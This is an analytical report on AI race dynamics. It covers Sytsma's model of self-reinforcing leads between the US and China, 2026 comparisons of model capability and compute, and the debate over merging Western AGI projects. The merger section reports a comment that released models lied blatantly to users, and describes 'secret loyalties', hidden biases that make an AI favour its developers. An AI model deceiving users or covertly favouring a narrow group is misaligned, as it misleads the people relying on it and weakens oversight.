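The simplest case has ample hardware and fast capital. Once the head start is over, φ, ξ and ψ are zero, and technology and deployment depend only on each other:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

To find out whether these gaps shrink, suppose both change at the same rate r, so that x = a·e^(rt) and z = b·e^(rt). Substituting these into the equations gives (r − λx)a = βb and (r − λz)b = ρa. Multiplying the two together removes a and b:

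(r − λx)(r − λz) = βρ

This quadratic has two solutions for r, which add up to λx + λz and multiply to λxλz − βρ. Both gaps close from any starting point only if both solutions are negative, which requires

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The first condition is that the two self-feedback terms, taken together, shrink the gaps. The second is that the forces helping the follower catch up are stronger than the loop in which use improves the technology and better technology brings more use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel, or deployment flywheel. If the loop is stronger, the lead grows even though each gap would have closed on its own.

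In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The catch-up product, λxλz, is 0.0625, which is larger than the flywheel product, βρ, at 0.005. The gaps therefore close, and the slower-fading part of the lead halves about every four years. In the "development flywheel" example, the follower catches up almost as easily, with both λ terms at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The catch-up product is now 0.04 and the flywheel product 0.81, so the gaps grow at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year, doubling about every year.

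Doubling the logarithm of a ratio squares the ratio. If the leader's technology starts out twice as good as the follower's, it would be four times as good after one year, 16 times after two, and 256 times after three. This is much faster than ordinary exponential growth, which is why the model so easily produces enormous gaps.

The model represents an intelligence explosion through λx. If λx is positive and λz is negative, their product is negative and can't exceed βρ, so the gaps always grow.

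### When hardware is scarce

A country can't deploy more AI than its hardware can run. When deployment hits that limit, the technology learns only from the systems actually running, so h replaces z in the first equation. With fast capital, the income gap becomes x + h, and the loop now runs through investment:

dx/dt = λx·x + β·h

dh/dt = μ·x + (λh + μ)·h

These equations have the same form as before, with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz. The gaps therefore close if λx + λh + μ is negative and λx(λh + μ) is greater than βμ. Since μ is at most 0.1 in the simulations and ρ can be as high as 1, scarcity usually weakens the loop. Applying both tests to Sytsma's four examples gives these results:

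| Example | Ample hardware: catch-up against reinforcement | Scarce hardware: catch-up against reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 > 0.005, closes | 0.06 > 0.0005, closes |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 < 0.08, grows | 0.015 > 0.010, closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 < 0.81, grows | 0.02 < 0.09, grows |
| Intelligence explosion | −0.01 < 0.01, grows | 0.005 < 0.015, grows |

Scarcity barely reverses the outcome in the "stable gap" example. The part of the lead that shrinks most slowly takes about 32 years to halve, so a follower would hardly notice that it was catching up. In the flywheel example, scarcity lengthens the doubling time of the gaps from one year to about four and a half, which gives the follower more time, but the gaps still grow.

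The leader can buy its way out of the shortage. It earns more from AI, spends part of that income on chips and data centres, runs more AI, and learns from running it. The follower faces the same shortage with less money, so a limit that at first held back both countries comes to hold back mainly the poorer one. With a hundred times the follower's income, a leader that put 10% of its output into hardware would spend ten times the follower's GDP on it every year.

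### What the simulations produced

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over a 20-year horizon, drawing each parameter independently from its range, with every value equally likely. The runs cover head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, under fast and slow capital. At the top of the range, a 24-month head start makes the leader about seven times better in each dimension. This advantage then fades exponentially, and the outcome depends on the model's feedback terms.

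To single out extreme outcomes, Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader reached a hundred times the follower's income.

| Head start | Capital | Gaps close | Gaps grow, but stay below 100-fold | 100-fold by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
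| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start has almost no effect on how often the gaps close, because the stability conditions don't contain φ, ξ or ψ. It only makes a growing gap larger at the start, so more runs reach the threshold in time. Slow capital mostly delays the result.

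Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx, the model's version of an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only 2 through the flywheel alone. Runs with an intelligence explosion took a median of about 10 years to reach that gap, and the fastest took three. Runs without one took a median of about 14.5 years.

Sytsma says the pure flywheel is rare because it requires narrow conditions. Although βρ exceeds λxλz in about 86% of draws with a negative λx across the report's ranges, hardware rarely stays ample while deployment grows rapidly. A flywheel can start the divergence, but it soon reaches the hardware limit, after which the outcome depends on investment.

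The middle column of results deserves some suspicion. Sytsma counts those runs as decisive economic advantage because the gaps are growing, but on average the leader's income is only about 30% higher after 20 years, which most people wouldn't call dominance. The economic routes tend to be slow. Of the runs that diverge without an intelligence explosion, only about one in eight reaches a hundredfold gap within the horizon.

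A hundredfold gap, on the other hand, would be extraordinary. To reach it, two countries that began level would need growth rates about 26 percentage points apart for 20 years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1% to 30%. One country would have to be near the top of that range while the other stayed near the bottom.

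### What a follower could do

Sytsma then took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" represents tight controls on advanced chips and restrictions on supply chains and infrastructure. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and procurement rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. It cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20%, and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak version of each policy changes the parameters by half as much, and the strong version by one and a half times as much.

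| Response at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, with intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, without |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in runs with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years in runs without one. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, so a single run changes its percentages by more than one point.

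The contrast between the two columns comes largely from the size of the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. With λx spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, that cut makes it negative in 12% of cases, which is close to the 11.5% that the policy saved. The weaker versions are similar. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would do far better, so the table mainly shows that a small change to a strong feedback isn't enough, and it provides little evidence about whether a government could stop an intelligence explosion.

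If the follower acts well before the gap reaches fivefold, strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the intelligence-explosion runs, roughly double the share when it acts later. Sytsma goes too far in concluding that early, weaker action beats late, stronger action across both policies and all mechanisms. Strength clearly matters without an intelligence explosion, where strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points and succeeds three times as often as weak denial at a fivefold gap.

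It is also unclear what denial by a follower would look like. American chip controls are denial by the leader. To deny the United States in the same way, China would need comparable control over something American companies can't replace. Such a policy could provoke a conflict. The model leaves out conflict, alliances, and countries other than the United States and China.

### People, factories and other countries

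Sytsma treats AI labour as a perfect substitute for human labour, so with enough AI, the economy no longer needs people. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its timing may change.

How much additional AI raises a country's effective labour depends on how easily AI replaces people. Suppose a country already has nine units of AI labour for each unit of human labour and adds 10% more AI. If AI is a perfect substitute for people, effective labour rises by about 9%. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 2, the rise is about 7.5%. If it is 0.5, meaning that AI and people work mostly as complements, the rise is about 1% and approaches zero as AI becomes more plentiful. The appendix concentrates on cases where AI eventually takes over, so its reassurance doesn't apply to an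 economy where some human tasks remain indispensable.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) raises a related problem. AI that does cognitive work becomes more valuable when combined with manual workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI systems might therefore direct workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. Competition between American AI companies could leave much of the profit in Germany too.

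The essay describes a different way one country could come to dominate economically. If a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the gap widens even if both have the same technology. But countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so a country would then need more than half of world output to leave all the others behind. The United States has about a quarter, but if its share rose as Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution, it would reach about 70%.

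Forethought considers the spread of technology the most serious objection to the idea that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world, and concludes that doing so would probably require a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop that spread. The leader would have to keep its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Sytsma's equations treat the speed of copying as a fixed number, although a government could slow it by giving up some of those sales, which its own firms would have good reasons to resist.

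### Constant parameters and no accidents

The model also keeps its parameters fixed as the gap grows, which produces absurd results at the top of the range. With λx at 0.5, a technology gap of 0.25, or 28%, would grow to about 5,500 in 20 years even without the other feedbacks. Because the gap is a logarithm, the leader's technology would then be better by a factor with more than 2,000 digits. Sytsma acknowledges that the equations are only an approximation near a reference point, and that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the model could settle at a very large but finite gap.

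It might also become harder. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's essay *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argues that leaks, spying and imitation happen at an ordinary human pace. If AI speeds up the leader's research while copying stays slow, λx would rise during the period in which Sytsma holds it constant. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the copying AI can do.

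Sytsma also assumes that nobody loses control of an AI system or misuses it, and says the findings hold only under that condition. The condition is hard to meet, because 96% of the hundredfold gaps come from intelligence explosions, during which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought a developer was most likely to lose control. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a model that drops the assumption. The follower starts six months behind, does its own research, and closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month by copying. Both sides face safety hazards, which each can reduce with its own safety knowledge, so the leader may not benefit from its lead.

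### Why half the runs is not an even chance

About 51% of all the simulations ended in a hundredfold gap. This figure is the share of a chosen set of assumptions that leads to such a gap. Sytsma chose the set to be wide, not to match anyone's beliefs about which values are likely, so the figure should not be read as a 51% chance that the winner of a race to AGI will dominate the world economy.

The range of λx matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws are positive, and within the ranges used, every run with a positive λx diverges. About 78% of those runs reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who put the chance of a positive λx at 10% and changed nothing else would get a hundredfold gap in about 13% of all runs, and someone who put it at 90% would get one in about 70%.

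The upper limit of 0.5 is itself shaky. Sytsma starts with the current growth rate of AI software efficiency, about 1.4 a year in logarithms, and supposes that automated research quadruples it, adding 4.2 a year. Sytsma then assumes that half of this extra progress counts towards technology quality and that a quarter of the result stays with the leader, which gives about 0.5. But this is how much the gap would grow each year, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when x is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good.

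Even when the limits are agreed, giving equal weight to every value between them isn't neutral, because the resulting percentages depend on whether λz or the half-life is weighted evenly. The range for λz corresponds to half-lives between about 1.9 and 7.7 years. Sytsma draws λz evenly, which puts the middle value at a half-life of 3.1 years. Drawing the half-life evenly would put it at 4.8 years, making catching up slower and divergence more common.

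Drawing the parameters independently also distorts the simulations. A company that sells its AI worldwide learns more from its customers, but it also gives rivals more chances to copy its models. High values of β might therefore tend to occur with strongly negative values of λx, and the simulations ignore any such link.

This kind of modelling is useful in the situation that RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes, where experts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities to attach to its parameters. Sytsma therefore presents the results as patterns across many assumptions, not as a forecast. In the robustness checks, changing capital's share of income, the depreciation rate or the hundredfold threshold barely affects the results. This is less reassuring than it looks, because those choices were never likely to matter much, whereas a different range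 for λx would.

The inequalities don't depend on the random draws, so better measurements could make them more informative. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast deployment grows, how much AI income is reinvested in hardware, and how much models improve through use. The sign of λx will be harder to establish, because a lead that widens for a year or two might be self-reinforcing or might only reflect a head start that hasn't run out yet.

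## How far ahead the leaders are in 2026

Sytsma's simulations gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. Most gaps that researchers measured between real AI developers in 2026 are near the bottom of that range, and the top American companies are even closer together.

### The leading companies

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on 23 October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in another issue that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. That is eight points above Gemini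 4 Argon, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The ranking depends on who runs the tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores from another tester, Artificial Analysis, for the same October day: 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6 Astra was joint third on this index but joint first on the other, so a difference of a few points is not good evidence of a lead.

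The lead has also changed hands. In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024), nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by company. OpenAI pulled ahead in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and its rate of progress roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company caught up and took the lead. Nostalgebraist suspects that each company's single speedup came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later.

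OpenAI and Anthropic have also made some of the same discoveries at nearly the same time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no algorithm could solve the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so Anthropic can't have taken the algorithm from it. OpenAI presumably had its proof for some time before publishing, so it isn't clear who was first.

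In early December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies found the same weaknesses. Both cases suggest that the companies' best models are close in ability, but they are poor evidence of the average gap, because people notice coincidences more readily than results that only one company reached.

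### Closed and open-weight models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points on an index designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

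When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest it will be until the next release, and most of the well-known figures were measured that way. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

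The gap was much wider in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks after setting the best result of each period to 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. By December 2024 the open-weight DeepSeek V3, at 94.1, was almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 95.5.

Other tests give longer lags than Raschka's three months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for the first months of 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of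 2025. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June, which suggests a lag of about five months, measured by the release of Kimi's weights.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles public test questions, sometimes without meaning to, so private tests are probably a better guide to general ability. The three-month figure may therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are.

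### The United States and China

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these lags also roughly measure how far behind China is in models. The gap in computing power is much wider. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That ratio of about seven to one is a little below the nine to one that Parrack uses. The figures count chips by where they ended up, so chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries are not included in China's share.

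*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite photographs. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on each building, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the computers inside could draw. Blurred fans and a plume of vapour suggested that buildings were running. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation.

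The Horinger site has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. One 910C does roughly 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or 3% to 12% counting only the uncertainty about Horinger. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

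China is much shorter of chips than of buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. Published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15, so the ratio is uncertain. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and finds that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

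### What three months are worth

A gap in months is the time a follower needs to reach a point the leader has already passed. How far apart the two are in capability also depends on how fast they are moving:

gap in capability = speed of progress × gap in time

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, which corresponded to eight ECI points, or two points a month. If progress doubled in speed and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 16 points. A similar speedup has already happened in Epoch AI's data, where the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Three months of 2025 therefore covered about as much progress as six months of 2023.

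OpenAI has published figures that show a far larger change. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well it does this by its loss on text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the text before it)

Here N is the number of tokens (pieces of words), and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and acknowledged that they would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". According to overfeed.news's summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

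*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to these data. They show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.7. Reaching that from 0.76 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

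A sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that capabilities are growing seven times faster. Loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Capability indices also show no matching break in trend in 2026. METR's tentative explanation for the gap between loss and capability is that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The indices might also be missing some progress, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that capabilities are getting harder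 to measure.

The acceleration may also be specific to OpenAI. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, around March 2026. OpenAI's record fits this fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that the large improvement came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up in 2026, and there is little reason to expect the new rate to last or to assume that Anthropic and Google had the same jump.

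Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Subtracting one company's loss from another's wouldn't give the size of the lead, because the companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. This makes it hard to apply Amodei's proposal to slow down by only as much as the lead allows.

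### Models that outsiders can't test

Nearly all these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The correction is simple, but outsiders rarely have the numbers for it:

real gap = public gap + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If Anthropic had Claude Fable 5.1 working internally for two months before its release, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for one month before releasing the weights, the real gap when the weights came out would have been about three months, not two. When two companies are almost level, this correction could change which one is ahead.

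Some of what remains private is important. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, but METR left that model out of its fit. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came from an internal model, and both companies found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Open-weight developers give up most of their secrecy when they publish, so the leaders are probably further ahead of them than the public gaps indicate.

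### One firm or an ecosystem

In *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, posted on LessWrong in May 2025, Hamish Low argues that the common picture of one firm building AGI, with a few people making the decisions, is misleading even if AI progress is rapid. He is right only if the leading developer depends on other organisations for things it can't quickly replace.

Nvidia clearly leads in AI chips. Most developers buy from it, and even Google, which designs its own chips, gets them through Broadcom. Huawei designs chips and runs data centres but is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but produce only about 11% as much computing power, because Nvidia would get nine times as much from each gigabyte. Epoch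 AI also expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

Developers also depend on landlords and cloud companies. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 60 operators of data centres in China, where the largest tenant leases a fifth of national capacity. Chinese companies have also been renting Nvidia chips abroad. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Washington and the American AI companies moved in November to cut off these rentals, smuggled chips and the use of American models' answers for training, all at once. Parekh forecasts that the American lead will grow as a result, from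 between three and six months to nine months.

The third bottleneck is money. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, for one-fourteenth the capacity of Colossus 2. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run contest between open and closed models as more about economics than ability. In an earlier review, Interconnects counted only four substantial providers of closed models.

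No developer can work alone, but the bottlenecks that make developers depend on others also keep the number of developers small. A shortage of chips and capital hurts newcomers more than companies that already have both. Some leading developers are also spending money to become less dependent. SpaceX, for example, builds models and owns the Colossus 2 data center. Low's post is more convincing about who will earn money from AGI, and who could obstruct it, than about how many firms will build it.

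A supplier that cuts off a company's chips also needs time to slow it down, because the chips already sold keep running. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows at the same rate, a company that received no new chips for a year would fall to 40% of its original share of the world's capacity. The loss would be serious over a year or two, but it would hardly matter in a software-only explosion lasting three months, the kind that Davidson and colleagues thought would concentrate power most. The supply-chain evidence therefore supports the ecosystem view best when progress is slow, although the post makes its claim for rapid progress too.

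### Is anyone winning?

No company has close to a decisive lead among the models outsiders can test. At least two companies are near the top, Google is not far behind, and a Chinese open-weight model follows within three to seven months on most tests. The change of leader from OpenAI to Anthropic is mild evidence against a strongly positive λx, Sytsma's term for a self-reinforcing technology lead. If being ahead had made OpenAI's progress much faster than its rivals', Anthropic would have struggled to catch up. But AI has only recently begun to do much of the research, so the past two years can't show what will happen once AI does most of it.

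The country with the most computing power, the United States, is much easier to identify. If AGI needs far more chips than anyone has now, the United States is well placed to develop it first, with several companies competing there.

Whether the present gaps are small enough to prevent a single winner depends on how long a takeoff would last. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff has nine slow months followed by three fast ones. A leader three months ahead would reach superintelligence just as its follower entered the fast phase, so Kimi's current lag would leave Moonshot far behind. Two companies ten days apart would go through almost the whole fast phase together. If the fast phase took only a week, however, the leader would finish it before the other company began.

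## Merging Western developers into one project

Several American companies are almost level in AI, and the US government could decide to replace them with a single project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, last updated March 2025) compares that choice with leaving several projects in competition. In a footnote to the EA Forum copy, the note defines centralising as either merging all AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Both would need heavy government involvement, though perhaps not formal nationalisation. "Western" mostly means American, because most of Google DeepMind's data centres are in the US and the note assumes that AGI will arrive too soon for developers outside the US and China to matter.

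The definition depends on how many projects do pretraining. If five companies each needed a licence for every large training run, there would still be five projects.

### The case for merging

Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence". Competing companies have a reason to build new capabilities first, even if safety work suffers. A single project would have no Western rival. If three companies each had a third of the chips, a merged project could also use three times as much computing power in one training run. It might then reach AGI sooner, with a longer lead over China, and use some of that lead to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work is especially valuable. The government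 could protect the project with its best security, and anyone who wanted to stop it would have to persuade fewer people.

Forethought thinks ending rivalry between Western firms would help less than it first appears. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation can slow down companies that remain separate. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products.

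Aaron Scher, who wrote the most detailed reply in favour of centralisation, had seen no such race to the top in the year before the note appeared, and doubted that companies would share valuable safety methods with competitors. Scher later added that several companies had released models that lied blatantly, and that many customers, Scher included, used them anyway because they were more capable. One of the note's authors agreed that this shifted the evidence, but only slightly, because a government project might be no better by default. The same author had also become more worried about racing, and now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

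### Whether the lead over China would grow

Whether a merger would lengthen the American lead depends on how China responds:

new lead = old lead + months the US gains − months China gains

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a merger brings American AGI forward by five months. If China responds by speeding up its own work by three months, the lead grows to eight months. If China speeds up by seven, the lead shrinks to four, and both countries reach AGI sooner than they would have without the merger.

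In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a reader asked why China would respond to the merger itself, since a model with given capabilities is equally worth stealing whoever built it. The reply was that a government which puts all its resources into AGI shows its rivals how much it thinks AGI is worth. China would then try harder both to build AGI and to steal it, and might interfere in other ways, such as blockading Taiwan. This is plausible, especially as most evidence suggests that Beijing isn't yet racing to AGI. But China may not have enough chips to speed up much, which Forethought lists as one way its best guess could be wrong. Epoch AI's 2026 figures on computing power make that possibility more credible.

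A longer lead helps only if the project uses the extra time. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically harder to stop development, even if its lead gave it time to do so.

It is also unclear whether the merged project would be faster. Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on the EA Forum copy, pointed out that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, failed training runs and research priorities. A single project would probably make these decisions worse than the best of several competing companies would. The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison because it started work that almost nobody in the West was doing, whereas private companies already spend heavily on AI. Gibbons (2026) argues more generally in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

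A commenter on LessWrong compared merging AI projects to what happened in nuclear fusion research. In the commenter's account, many small fusion projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, but progress became very slow after funding went to a few very large machines of one design, the tokamak. Another reader replied that the materials and electronics weren't ready, so centralisation may have been a result of how difficult fusion was.

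Some supporters of merging would welcome a slowdown, because it would give researchers more time to solve alignment. This is reasonable, but it conflicts with the argument for pooling computing power, because a merger that slows American development also shortens the American lead unless China slows down too.

### What disappears with the competitors

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing developers employ people who understand the technology and have a reason to expose a rival's misconduct. Their scrutiny matters most for what the note calls secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI system favour its developers or some small group. With only one developer, hardly anyone outside it would have the expertise to find them.

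Competition also makes companies sell their best models. A company that keeps its newest system to itself loses customers to one that doesn't, but a single project could do so without losing customers. One commenter on the note objected that a monopolist would still want the revenue and could charge very high prices. The authors replied that it could sell weaker models at a large mark-up and keep the strongest for itself. Everyone outside the project would then have weaker AI, as well as less influence over the project.

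Finally, merging would make developers less independent of the government. Any AGI developer will probably work closely with Washington, but the president's time is limited, so Forethought expects that each project would have closer ties to the government if there were fewer of them. The merged project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the project and the government would be less able to check each other. Forethought thinks this would make a coup easier.

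A footnote describes an exception. If competing American companies would otherwise get so far ahead that the United States could dominate China, a merger that slowed them down would leave power more evenly spread between the two countries. The footnote gives this scenario little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

### Fewer targets and stronger attacks

One project has fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. The LessWrong discussion includes the objection that security across several projects is only as good as that of the weakest. Scher illustrated this with invented numbers. If an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project and a 33% chance against each of three, the chance that at least one of the three attacks succeeds is

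1 − 0.67³ = 0.70

On this calculation, three projects are safer than one only if the chance of theft from each is below about 21%. This assumes that the three break-ins are independent. If all three projects used the same government-designed security, an attacker who couldn't get past it at one company would probably fail at the others too, and the combined chance would be closer to 33% than to 70%. The calculation also assumes that the companies' models are worth about the same to a thief, although Scher noted that the companies need similar models anyway if they are to balance each other's power.

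A merger could also raise the 50%. The project would be the most valuable target in the world, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. It might not be a smaller target, either. In the note's example, a government merges three companies with 100 employees each, then expands the project to 1,000 people to beat China. The project would have one set of security systems instead of three, but more than three times as many people who could be bribed or careless.

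Forethought concludes that a merger would make theft harder but give attackers more reason to attempt it, so the overall effect is unclear. A merger would probably do more to stop terrorists and small states than to stop China, which has the skill for a difficult attack and would have more reason to try one. In the discussion, one author expected the US government to be able to give two to five projects level-four security, and perhaps level five, on a five-level scale. Other researchers put AI companies at level two or three. If so, the security argument supports having a few projects more than having exactly one.

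### The best guess and the safeguards

Forethought mainly concludes that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging would be harmful overall because it would concentrate power. It thinks the benefits wouldn't outweigh that harm, because regulation could control most of the racing between Western companies and several projects could have adequate security.

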